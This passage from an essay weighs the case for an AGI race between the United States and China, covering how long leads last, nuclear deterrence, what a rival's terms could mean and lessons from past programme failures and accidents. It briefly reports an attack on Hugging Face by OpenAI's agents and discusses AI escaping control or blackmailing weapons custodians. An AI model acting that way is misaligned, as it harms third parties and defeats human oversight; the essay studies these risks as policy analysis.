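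These results apply only to a follower that controls something the leader needs. The United States and its allies have some of this power over China through advanced chips. A Chinese government that fell behind would find it harder to cut off American chips, and a smaller country might have nothing to withhold. The model assumes the policy's effects, so it can't show whether a particular follower could achieve them.

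The model may make leads too durable. Sytsma assumes that the strength of catching up stays constant however large the gap. He notes that if imitation became easier as the gap grew, fewer leads would grow without limit, and some would level off at a large size. He also leaves out alliances and other political responses. In his preface he describes falling behind as "essentially permanent", but in his conclusion he allows that a follower could, in principle, still contest the lead.

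Sytsma's most important omission for the racing argument is loss of control. He assumes that AGI systems reliably do what their operators intend, so his results apply only to a leader that has already solved the control problem. They describe what a rival's success might look like but don't estimate how likely a country that races to AGI is to succeed.

### Could AGI neutralise a nuclear deterrent?

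A leader 100 times richer than its rival would still have to turn that wealth into power over the rival. Sytsma leaves open whether an economic advantage would bring military or political dominance. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that it mostly wouldn't bring dominance over a nuclear-armed state.

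Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States, 2% of China's, and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. Today an invader would risk losing cities even if it won every battle, because a country with nuclear weapons can strike a population without first defeating the army that defends it. A larger economy doesn't remove this danger. To remove it, AGI would have to give its owner either a first strike that destroyed all the other side's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

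A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. If an attacker had an independent 95% chance of sinking each of 12 submarines, it would have only a 54% chance of sinking them all. To have a 99% chance of sinking all 12, it would need a success rate above 99.9% for each one. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could give a leader a reliable estimate of the odds.

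The defender could meanwhile make the task harder by deploying decoys, keeping weapons disconnected from computer networks, and moving them at random. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, a country could put its missile submarines in a large lake, out of reach of the enemy's navy. A country could respond to a perfect missile shield with missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones, or bombs smuggled into the other country in advance. Russia already has a programme for one such weapon, Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that it developed partly out of concern about American missile defences.

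Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one, and nuclear conflict to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state that cares more about its survival can outbid a richer one that only wants to dominate it. Nuclear deterrence therefore protects a country's vital interests better than its minor ones. Fearon accepts that AGI could help the leading country seize territory that matters less to its opponent, and that China could use better targeting against American forces in an attack on Taiwan.

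The calculation above assumes that submarines hide independently of one another. But a breakthrough in detection could expose all of them at once, which would make the calculation far too reassuring. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that AI-based intelligence could reveal the positions of warheads, missiles and submarines, and that autonomous weapons could disable command systems before anyone could respond. They add that faster military decisions would leave less time to correct mistakes.

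A government might also act on a mistaken belief that its deterrent was about to fail. The introduction to the collection that includes Fearon's chapter makes this point, drawing on a chapter by Karl Mueller, who argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of AI as well as on what it can do. Even if Fearon is right about the technology, his argument might not reassure the leaders who control nuclear weapons.

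Countermeasures such as building new submarines or reorganising nuclear command would take more than a few weeks, and Fearon acknowledges that such delays could matter. But the leading state would face delays too, because it would need sensors, missiles and factories as well as plans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that a country is unlikely to turn an advance in AI into military dominance quickly. If robotics continues to improve slowly, the number of drones and missiles a country can produce may matter more than having the best model.

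For the United States and China, Fearon's argument is convincing enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts world domination. Both have time to strengthen their arsenals before AGI arrives, and a small surviving force is enough to make conquest a terrible gamble. The argument is weakest against an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to this, although he doubts that nuclear security would then be among our five biggest problems.

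His argument is much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, unless a nuclear-armed ally would protect them. And a deterrent that prevents invasion doesn't stop the leading country from writing technical standards or setting the terms of trade. A country can therefore survive militarily and still lose influence over international rules, but in step 2, losing either is often treated as losing both.

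### How long have leads lasted so far?

The American nuclear monopoly, the obvious precedent for a country reaching a decisive technology first, lasted about four years. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed American designs to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was closely based on the American plutonium bomb.

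The American nuclear monopoly didn't bring world domination while it lasted. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. A more ruthless American government might have kept the monopoly by force, and some Americans did argue for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a weapon. The episode is therefore good evidence that a lead can disappear quickly when the leader won't go to war to keep it, but weaker evidence about a leader that would.

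Leads in AI have been much shorter. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of what AI models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

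These are contests between companies, and several of the leading companies are American. OpenAI and Anthropic can hire each other's staff and buy similar chips, which a Chinese laboratory can't do as easily. The lag between open-weight and closed models is a somewhat better guide to the gap between countries, because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

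Open-weight models' lag isn't shrinking, however. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months and about 7 points, and says it has widened slightly since October 2025. The lag also depends on the test, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that it was about seven months on a benchmark of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

Even an accurate measure of this lag would cover only one of Sytsma's gaps, the one in technology. A country whose models are four months behind could be years behind in the hardware to run them. Outsiders also can't test unreleased models, so a laboratory that reserved its best system for its own research could have a larger lead than public rankings suggest.

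Theft could close the technology gap faster than honest research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, of which only the highest would reliably keep out a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 and think that reaching level 4 or 5 would take more than a few months of quick fixes. A rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could use the model without paying to train it. Even without breaking in, a rival can train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation.

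Thieves who steal a model's weights still need the chips to run it and people who can improve it, and by the time they have both, the original owner may have a better model. Theft therefore makes a lasting lead in technology less likely, but it does little to stop a leader whose advantage comes from hardware. Either side can steal from the other, so if the United States can't keep its model secrets from China, part of what it gains by racing will help China catch up.

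### What happens once AI speeds up AI research?

The short leads in the nuclear monopoly and the recent rankings may be a poor guide to how long a lead would last once an AI system can do the work of AI researchers. Such a system would help its owner design the next one, whereas an atomic bomb didn't help its owner design the next bomb.

Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader automates its research and begins to make progress four times as fast. When the follower automates its own research four months later, the leader has made 16 months of progress at the old pace. The follower is still four months behind, but the gap in capability is four times as large. If research speeds up further with each new system, the gap may keep growing.

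Sytsma used a similar idea to choose his highest value for λx. Better software alone was doubling the amount of useful work that AI developers could get from a given amount of computing power about every six months. Research by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggested that automation could make this progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma took a fourfold speed-up, assumed that half of software progress mattered for the technology gap, and assumed that a quarter of the leader's extra progress would stay out of the follower's reach:

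0.25 × 0.5 × (4 - 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounded this to 0.5. At that value, the technology gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, would double in about 17 months. The result depends on the two fractions, which are assumptions. If the leader could keep only a tenth of its extra progress to itself, the result would be 0.21.

The calculation also describes a lead that widens by a fixed amount each year, but in the model's equation the lead widens in proportion to its size. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that point, the lead grows faster in the equation than the calculation supports, so the model may exaggerate how often a large lead becomes overwhelming.

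Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give other reasons to doubt that a lead would last. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the leader will slow down while the follower still has easier improvements to make. They also question whether any single advance would bring a decisive strategic advantage. If AI systems progress through numbered levels, a level 30 system might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A leader would then need to get many levels ahead before its rivals copied its work or, in desperation, sabotaged it.

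An intelligence explosion is the most plausible way to get that far ahead, but it would also be one of the hardest situations in which to keep control of AI. People would have less time to test each system before the next one replaced it, and the systems themselves would do more of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a decisive strategic advantage requires someone to remain in control of the AI that provides it. An official who fears that China will gain permanent dominance through an intelligence explosion therefore assumes that China can keep control of a rapid series of more and more capable systems while cutting the time for safety work to win.

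## How much worse would a rival's terms be, and is the rival trying to set them?

If China built AGI first, kept control of it and stayed ahead, the harm to other countries would depend on what it then demanded of them and whether they could ever undo it. In the worked example, increasing the harm of a rival's success from 0.2 to 3 raised the threshold for C, the harm of losing control, from about 5.7 to 21.4.

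### What "global terms" could mean

Officials who warn that a rival will set global terms rarely say what those terms would be. The table lists four possibilities, starting with the easiest to undo.

| Terms | What the leader would decide | What it would take to undo them |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models and chips | Who can buy or use the best AI, and at what price | A change of mind by the leader, or a substitute from elsewhere |
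| Technical standards | Which systems work together, and which tests a product has to pass | Years of replacing equipment |
| Military coercion | What other states may do with their territory, trade and alliances | A new balance of force, and even that won't bring back the dead |
| Rules on surveillance and speech | What people may say, and what the state may know about them | A political movement of the kind these rules suppress |

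The United States has already shown how quickly a leader can change the terms of access. The technology analyst Paul Triolo lists the main steps in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Washington imposed sweeping limits on China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. In April 2025 it banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. A month later it withdrew a Biden-era rule on which countries could receive AI hardware, intending to replace it.

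Followers can also adapt. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), Chinese developers responded to the export controls with models that need less computing power, better software, and hardware that complied with the rules. Terms of access become hard to escape only if a follower falls too far behind to find a substitute.

Standards last longer because people build on top of them. Rapley (2026) points out in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that China has a formal set of rules for AI at home and offers it as a model to trading partners that adopt Chinese AI. A partner could later write its own rules. But if its hospitals and ministries ran on Chinese systems by then, removing them would be slow and expensive, as removing Huawei equipment was for American carriers.

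Military coercion can do permanent damage, but it works only while the leader's forces outmatch everyone else's. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects with a lead in AI could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) quotes the passage and objects that a better model doesn't produce drones by itself. He thinks "lead" is nearly meaningless without specifying which capability is ahead, by how much and for how long.

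Rules on surveillance and speech are the hardest to undo because they make it harder for people who want to repeal them to find one another and organise. But a government can't easily impose these rules on foreigners without one of the other kinds of power. A country that buys Chinese surveillance software can stop using it if its rulers want to and China can't punish them for it.

A rival's terms would be close to permanent only if it could both coerce other countries and suppress opposition inside them. An official who mainly expects Chinese standards and expensive access to Chinese models should rate the harm from a rival's success closer to 0.2 than to 3.

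### Could AI make an autocracy permanent?

Aschenbrenner fears something much worse than unfavourable standards. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that authoritarians could use superintelligence to conquer the world and "to enforce total control internally".

Autocrats have always needed other people to keep them in power, and those people have often turned on them. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups.

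A coup requires officers who can plot in secret and troops who will follow them. AI that reads messages and tracks movements could expose the plot, and drones that obey only the ruler could replace the troops. A revolt often succeeds because soldiers refuse to fire on the crowd, and a ruler whose soldiers are machines would not face that refusal. Strikes would also lose their force once AI did most of the work.

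Death is harder for a ruler to guard against. Factions fight over the succession, and the winner may abandon the old ruler's policies, as Khrushchev did when he denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death. But a ruler could instruct AI systems to keep enforcing his rules after his death, so that no heir could change them.

If one such regime governed the whole world, no foreign army could defeat it, and its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with or escape to. A rival's success would then be permanent in the full sense of step 2, and an official could reasonably put its harm at 3 or much higher.

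China's security agencies are already using AI to head off threats to the regime. Jake Rinaldi and Shanshan Mei studied the agencies' professional journals and planning documents for RAND's *The Future of China’s Internal Security Apparatus* (2026) and found descriptions of platforms that detect corruption, monitor particular people and networks, and flag possible unrest early. The Ministry of Public Security has built the most extensive systems, which include profiles of the whole population.

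Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to the Chinese intelligence services, wants to go further. In November 2026 he called for a national network that would use AI to combine data from across the state and monitor threats in real time, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026).

Rinaldi and Mei also found that these systems create new weaknesses. A central platform is a single point of failure, acting on predictions produces more false alarms, and local officials still have strong reasons to manipulate the data. AGI might solve some of these problems. But a ruler who replaced his generals with AI would depend on the few people who could change its instructions, and they could carry out a coup without soldiers. He would also need the AI to stay loyal through decades of upgrades, which is much harder than any control problem solved so far.

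Another problem with citing entrenched autocracy as a reason to race is that China doesn't have to reach AGI first to watch its own citizens. A system a few months behind the best American one may be good enough, and an American victory wouldn't by itself take it away. The harm from losing the race should therefore include only what a Chinese lead would add, mainly the spread of such control to other countries.

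### Would a victory at home be much better?

An American president could use the same technology to stay in power. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence" as a risk alongside takeover by AI. Courts and elections limit a president because soldiers, police and officials are willing to refuse unlawful orders. A president whose forces were mostly machines would need far fewer people to cooperate, and so would the head of a company whose AI controlled those machines.

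Democratic institutions still make this less likely. American employees can take evidence of abuse to a newspaper, a court or a member of Congress, and voters can remove a government before it has finished taking over. The Chinese Communist Party allows no organised opposition and has detained Uyghurs on a vast scale, so there are good reasons to fear its terms more. But the choice is between the people who would be in charge when AGI arrived, and comparing American ideals with Chinese practice exaggerates the gap between them.

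Racing may also weaken the protections that make an American victory preferable. A secret national programme would give very few people control of the technology. In 2025, Triolo already saw the leading American companies and the government moving towards closed development, and he expected other governments, including allies, to find it harder to tell how close anyone was to AGI.

Suppose the government's success in the worked example has a 25% chance of ending in a domestic tyranny as bad as a rival's success. The government's success is then worth 0.5 instead of 1, and the threshold for C falls from 10.2 to 7.9.

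A foreign victory might also do less harm than it seems. If AGI made its owner enormously rich, the owner could raise living standards elsewhere at little cost to itself. Leaders of either country might do this out of generosity, for prestige or to keep the peace. If there is an even chance that a Chinese government would share enough to cancel the harm, the expected harm from a rival's success is 0.5, and the threshold falls to 7.4. With both adjustments, it falls to 5.1.

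Sharing would probably come with conditions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a strategy in Amodei's 2024 essay under which authoritarian countries would adopt liberal democracy in return for the economic benefits of AI or face a superior military. A Chinese government might instead demand support for its claim to Taiwan. Neither condition would be trivial, but both would leave the countries subject to them much better off than total domination would.

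Some people who expect AGI to be very difficult to control even wonder whether a Chinese lead would be safer. They argue that because the Party refuses to tolerate any rival centre of power, it would be quick to shut down an AI system it couldn't control. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, also sees China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control.

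But a government can't stop a dangerous system it doesn't know about, and autocracies are bad at hearing bad news. Soviet authorities kept known flaws in the Chernobyl reactor design from operators. In Wuhan, police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang after he warned colleagues about a new virus. An engineer in a Chinese laboratory might likewise decide it was safer not to report an AI system's strange behaviour.

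Amodei, by contrast, writes in a passage Bauschard quotes that Chinese projects will run alignment risks (the risk that an AI pursues goals other than its developers') that American companies are "carefully preventing". The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is hard to reconcile with that claim. Bauschard also notes that Amodei warns AI could escape human control, but writes about China as if it could reliably control AI as a weapon.

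All these comparisons assume that somebody remains in control. On the example's scale, a government's own safe success and its rival's are 2 points apart. If C is above 3, loss of control is more than 2 points from either. Anyone who thinks loss of control could kill everyone would presumably put C far above 3, because billions of people would go on living under Chinese terms, and their descendants might overturn those terms. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the difference as one of who ends up at the top. A state with a decisive advantage could rule over the other states, but a superintelligence that escaped control might rule over all of them.

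This is a strong reason to fear loss of control more than a Chinese victory, but whether to race still depends on how much racing adds to the risk of losing control. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to bring an unbreakable world tyranny may also deny that the two outcomes in which humans keep control are close in value.

### The view from countries that are not racing

Most governments will live under terms that someone else sets, whoever wins. Many are already negotiating those terms with American companies. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares today's "sovereign AI" deals with historical oil concessions. Under the AI deals, companies supply the computing infrastructure, while the host country opens up its land and resources. In India, Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers, and local companies in its programme build services on its Hindi-language model.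 Even if the chips are in India, an Indian government that fell out with Washington could find it hard to replace them.

Allies of the leading powers may not have much choice either. Triolo writes that the 2022 chip controls drew Japan and the Netherlands into the contest against their will, because the American rules also applied outside the United States.

Such countries might see the race very differently, because they bear the full extra risk of a disaster and get little or none of the benefit of winning. Suppose, in the worked example, that a government with no AGI programme of its own scores an American victory at -0.3 and a Chinese one at -0.7. It prefers an American victory, but American racing improves its expected score only if C is below about 2.5. A country that scores both at -0.5 would welcome American racing only if it thought loss of control was less bad than living under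 the winner.

Their interests also differ from one another. Taiwan has far more to fear from Chinese military dominance than Brazil does, and might accept a lot of extra risk to prevent it. A Cuban official who has spent a career under American sanctions might prefer a Chinese victory to an American one. Many governments in between would probably do best with two suppliers of roughly equal strength, because each would have to offer better terms to keep their business.

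### Where the race story came from

The case for racing also assumes that the rival is trying to reach AGI first. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies and their allies promoted that idea in Washington. One of the four also wrote the Transformer article, which covers much of the same history.

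American fears of losing to China took hold in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon found these fears useful. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

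Under President Biden, the argument came to centre on AGI. Several officials and the researchers who advised them believed that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first lasting dominance. Those beliefs helped produce the chip controls. The Trump administration also invoked the race, but to justify looser regulation. After attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang told the new president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

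Members of Congress also heard that American companies were building the nation's values into AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, calls this belief "AI nationalism". One speaker at the hearings used the rivalry to argue against domestic rules, warning against adopting the kind of regulations China had put in place.

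A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but it doesn't make the claim false. Vaccine makers, for example, profit from real epidemics. The Transformer article accepts that some people who promote the race sincerely believe in it. It also reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, is Transformer's main funder and funded two research centres that shaped the Biden policy. So tracing the funding won't show who is right about China.

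Wang now emphasises a different danger. In November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI and urged the whole industry to change course, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### What is China trying to do?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, rejects the idea that the rival is trying to set the terms, titling his 2026 chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction". Rendall and colleagues cite the chapter when they argue that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence tend to dismiss it as science fiction. They conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Aschenbrenner partly agrees, since his 2024 warning was about what would happen "once the CCP wakes up to AGI".

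Much official Chinese writing treats AI as a way to improve factories and public services. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays in a Party journal, Yang Jianlei describes AI as a new "production tool" and warns that treating it as a kind of mind could lead to strategic misjudgement. He thinks China's advantages are its electricity supply, its data and the millions of manufacturers that can try AI out, and he wants China to stop copying the Western habit of adding ever more computing power. But he also wants China to move from following to leading, which he calls a key task.

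Rapley compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. The comparison may be too neat, because China could still be trying to win a longer race, but it explains why Beijing might invest heavily in AI without trying to reach AGI by a particular date.

Chinese security officials describe technology as a contest in which other countries are trying to hold China back. In April 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed the technology contest between great powers among six threats to the country (Trivium China, 2026). Fu accused unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain adversaries, and called for less dependence on foreign technology. In an October article translated in Ginger River's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, the network scientist Liu Yunjie called computing power a matter of national security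 and proposed linking China's computing centres into one high-performance network.

These are mostly plans for self-reliance, and a government could adopt them purely for protection. But the same chips and networks would also help it reach AGI first. American officials can't tell the two purposes apart by counting data centres, and Chinese officials have the same problem when they look at the United States.

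Chinese companies have stated much grander aims than the government has. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence. He called AGI a starting point and described three stages, in which AI would first learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself and surpass them. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan (more than $50 billion) to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

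Other companies are also discussing AI that improves itself. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a survey of recent Chinese statements, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but mostly don't yet take superintelligence seriously. Wu's roadmap is an obvious exception, although he presented it in a speech to cloud customers, so it was also a sales pitch.

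This is the best evidence that China is in the race. It shows that capable Chinese companies want to build the technology that American officials worry about, and the state could take over their work. It doesn't show that the companies or the Party want to use AGI to dictate terms to the rest of the world. American laboratories announced similar ambitions years before Congress heard a proposal for a national AGI programme.

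The Party's publications have begun to openly discuss the risk of losing control of AI. In January the *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a dialogue with AI safety researcher Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) appeared on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. Zhong wrote that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, and blamed that risk on the American preference for markets over safety. He rejected any refusal to develop AI and called for faster governance instead.

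According to jacquesthibs, *Qiushi* went further on 16 November 2026, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

The article's authority is disputed, and some may read it as the journal's own view and no sign of a change in policy. The meaning of its key phrase is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 loosely to mean a burst of intelligence, which needn't involve AI that redesigns itself. The article also doesn't call for slower development. It is good evidence that people close to the leadership can now discuss human extinction in print, but weak evidence that the leadership would give up anything to prevent it.

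The available evidence suggests that the rival's government wants to be strong in AI and independent of American technology, and that its companies would like to reach AGI. There is much less evidence of a national effort to reach AGI first and set terms for everyone else. If that is right, an American government that held back would be less likely to lose the race than in the worked example. In the version of that example where it held back and still came first 40% of the time, racing was worthwhile only if C was below 3.4.

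Beijing's aims could change quickly, especially if its leaders came to believe the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage. Moving the country's best chips and researchers into one secret programme would be a much clearer sign of such a change than another speech about leading the world in AI.

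## Can a government recover when its own AI programme fails?

Step 1 of the argument is that a government can live with the failure of its own AI programme. Some evidence comes from Japan, Britain and the Soviet Union, which all fell short in computing or AI during the twentieth century. Japan and Britain recovered at least partly, but the Soviet Union never caught up.

### Three programmes that fell short

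In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could reason, using many processors at once to draw conclusions from stored facts and rules. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

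By June 1992 the Japanese government was offering the software from its Fifth Generation project free to anyone, even foreigners, according to a New York Times article that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The project had missed many of its goals, and the computer industry had moved in a different direction while the engineers kept to their plan. In a more favourable evaluation that month, the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992) wrote that the project had reached its technical goals and shown that its approach was practical, but had not shown that it was better than the alternatives.

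Japan recovered quickly from the failure of its Fifth Generation project. A Fujitsu machine was the world's fastest supercomputer by November 1993, and Japanese machines held the title again in 2011 and 2020. Edward Feigenbaum, whose 1983 book had warned Americans about the Fifth Generation, said in 1994 that Japanese companies faced few barriers to adopting expert systems (programs that capture human expertise), according to the Stanford University News Service. American companies built a long lead in software and later in AI, but much of that lead came from cheap general-purpose computers and the programs that ran on them. A better Japanese reasoning machine would have done little to prevent it.

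Britain's setback began in 1972, when the Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. He found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and thought real benefits were at least 25 years away, according to Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018). After the council published his report in 1973, the government stopped supporting AI research at most universities. Wikipedia's *AI winter* lists Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex as the places where it continued.

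The loss of confidence lasted almost a decade, according to the introduction to an online copy of the *Lighthill 1973 Report*. A review meeting in September 1982 led to new AI funding within the Alvey Programme, a £350 million computing effort that the government set up in response to the Fifth Generation. Policy@Manchester notes that Alvey did little to train people, involve users or encourage patient investment.

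British research eventually recovered, but much of the reward went abroad. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and became one of the world's leading AI laboratories, but Google bought it in 2014. Britain was also fortunate that its main competitor slowed down when the American military's research agency cut its AI funding in the early 1970s.

According to Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, the Soviet Union had a working stored-program electronic computer in 1951, before any other country in continental Europe. But its leaders saw little need for computers outside science and engineering, and by the mid-1960s the American lead was overwhelming. Moscow decided to copy IBM's highly successful System/360 family of computers. The official history dates the decision to December 1969, but Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, points out that a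 senior Soviet official had leaked it about five years earlier.

Copying a proven design reduced the risk of choosing a bad one, but it didn't close the gap. The copies, called Ryad, reached users seven to eight years after IBM's originals. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated that the lag was about four years longer for ordinary users, after allowing for quantity, quality and value for money. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) predicted that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would still be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. The Soviet Union still hadn't caught up when it dissolved in 1991.

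The United States therefore gained a lasting lead, although it was already far ahead when the Soviets chose to copy IBM. But the lead didn't let Washington dictate terms to Moscow. In 1985 the CIA thought the Soviets had enough computers for their most important military projects and that shortages would mainly hurt other users. Soviet nuclear weapons also still protected the country from conquest, which is consistent with Fearon's argument.

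One reason the outcomes differed is how much each country staked on a single plan. The Fifth Generation's yearly budget was less than 1% of what Japan's electronics and communications equipment industry spent on research and development, according to Wikipedia's *Fifth Generation Computer*. Ryad made up nearly the entire Soviet-bloc effort in general-purpose computers. A crash programme that absorbed most of a country's AI researchers and chips would be closer to Ryad, and its failure would be harder to recover from than the Japanese case suggests.

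The Soviet system made matters worse. Secrecy kept engineers from learning about one another's work, factory managers had little reason to take risks, and central planning made it hard to change a design. The United States would probably recover from a failed programme more easily, unless the programme brought in the same secrecy and central control.

### What it takes to repair an accident

To recover from a contained accident, people have to notice the harm, be able to shut down its source, and have the staff and equipment to deal with what remains. The nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl show how each of these can go wrong.

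Early on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but its fuel kept giving off heat, and a relief valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators assumed it had closed, concluded that the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before someone realised what was wrong and closed a backup valve.

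About half the core melted, but the building around the reactor held in most of the radioactive material. The clean-up took about 14 years and cost roughly a billion dollars. Automatic shutdown and a strong building gave the operators enough time to recover from a serious misunderstanding.

When operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, pressed the emergency shutdown button on 26 April 1986, the control rods briefly increased the power as they entered the reactor, and the reactor exploded. The authorities took about 36 hours to begin evacuating the nearby city of Pripyat. They acknowledged the accident publicly only on 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected radiation from it.

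The Soviet state then sent several hundred thousand people to clean up, and by November they had enclosed the ruined reactor in concrete and steel. The other three reactors at the site went back into service, and the last of them ran until 2000. The country survived the accident, but most of the people who left Pripyat never moved back.

Recovering from an AI accident would require someone to notice the harm, a way to turn off every copy of the system, and engineers whom the system can't lock out. OpenAI could still contain its agents after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, but in a loss of control at least one of these conditions would be missing.

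An industry may not recover from an accident even if the site does. In 2012 the American nuclear regulator approved the construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island was only part of the reason for this gap. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had already led companies to cancel orders, but the accident brought stricter rules and more public opposition, which made new reactors harder to build.

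Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not deter governments from racing. The slowdown in nuclear power doesn't refute him, because no government feared that a rival with more power stations would dominate it. But it shows that voters and regulators can hold back a technology long after engineers have dealt with an accident. If an AI accident had that effect in only one country, that country's rival could win the race even though the damage was repairable.

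### Do rivals share the loss?

A rival can learn from another country's failure if someone explains what went wrong. Learning this way can be difficult even within one country. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency water. They found the problem before it damaged the core, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received a clear warning about it.

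After the 1979 accident, American nuclear companies set up an institute to exchange such lessons. Chernobyl led operators from East and West to form a similar world association in 1989, before the Cold War had ended. Nuclear operators had reason to cooperate, since an accident anywhere could turn voters against all of them. Italy, for example, held a referendum after Chernobyl and had closed its last reactors by 1990. AI companies in a race would have a similar interest in preventing accidents, but explaining one might reveal how their best systems work.

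When a programme falls short, the harm is usually limited to the country that runs it and its allies. An undated CIA memo describes how Moscow persuaded Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland to put less effort into their own computer plans and help with the Ryad computer project. Those countries shared in the resulting delays, while the United States kept its lead.

An accident can also leave a competitor better off. France kept building reactors after Three Mile Island and got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power by 1990. Other countries may learn from such a failure, but they do not have to wait for the country where it happened to recover.

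The case for racing can hold even if a country bears the loss from failure alone, because that loss can still be much smaller than permanent domination by a rival. Suppose, in the worked example, that the worst thing a race could cause was a contained accident a fifth as bad as a rival's success. C would be 0.2, so racing would score -0.04 and holding back -0.54. A government that expected no worse failure would have a strong case for racing, provided it was right about how harmful and lasting a rival's success would be.

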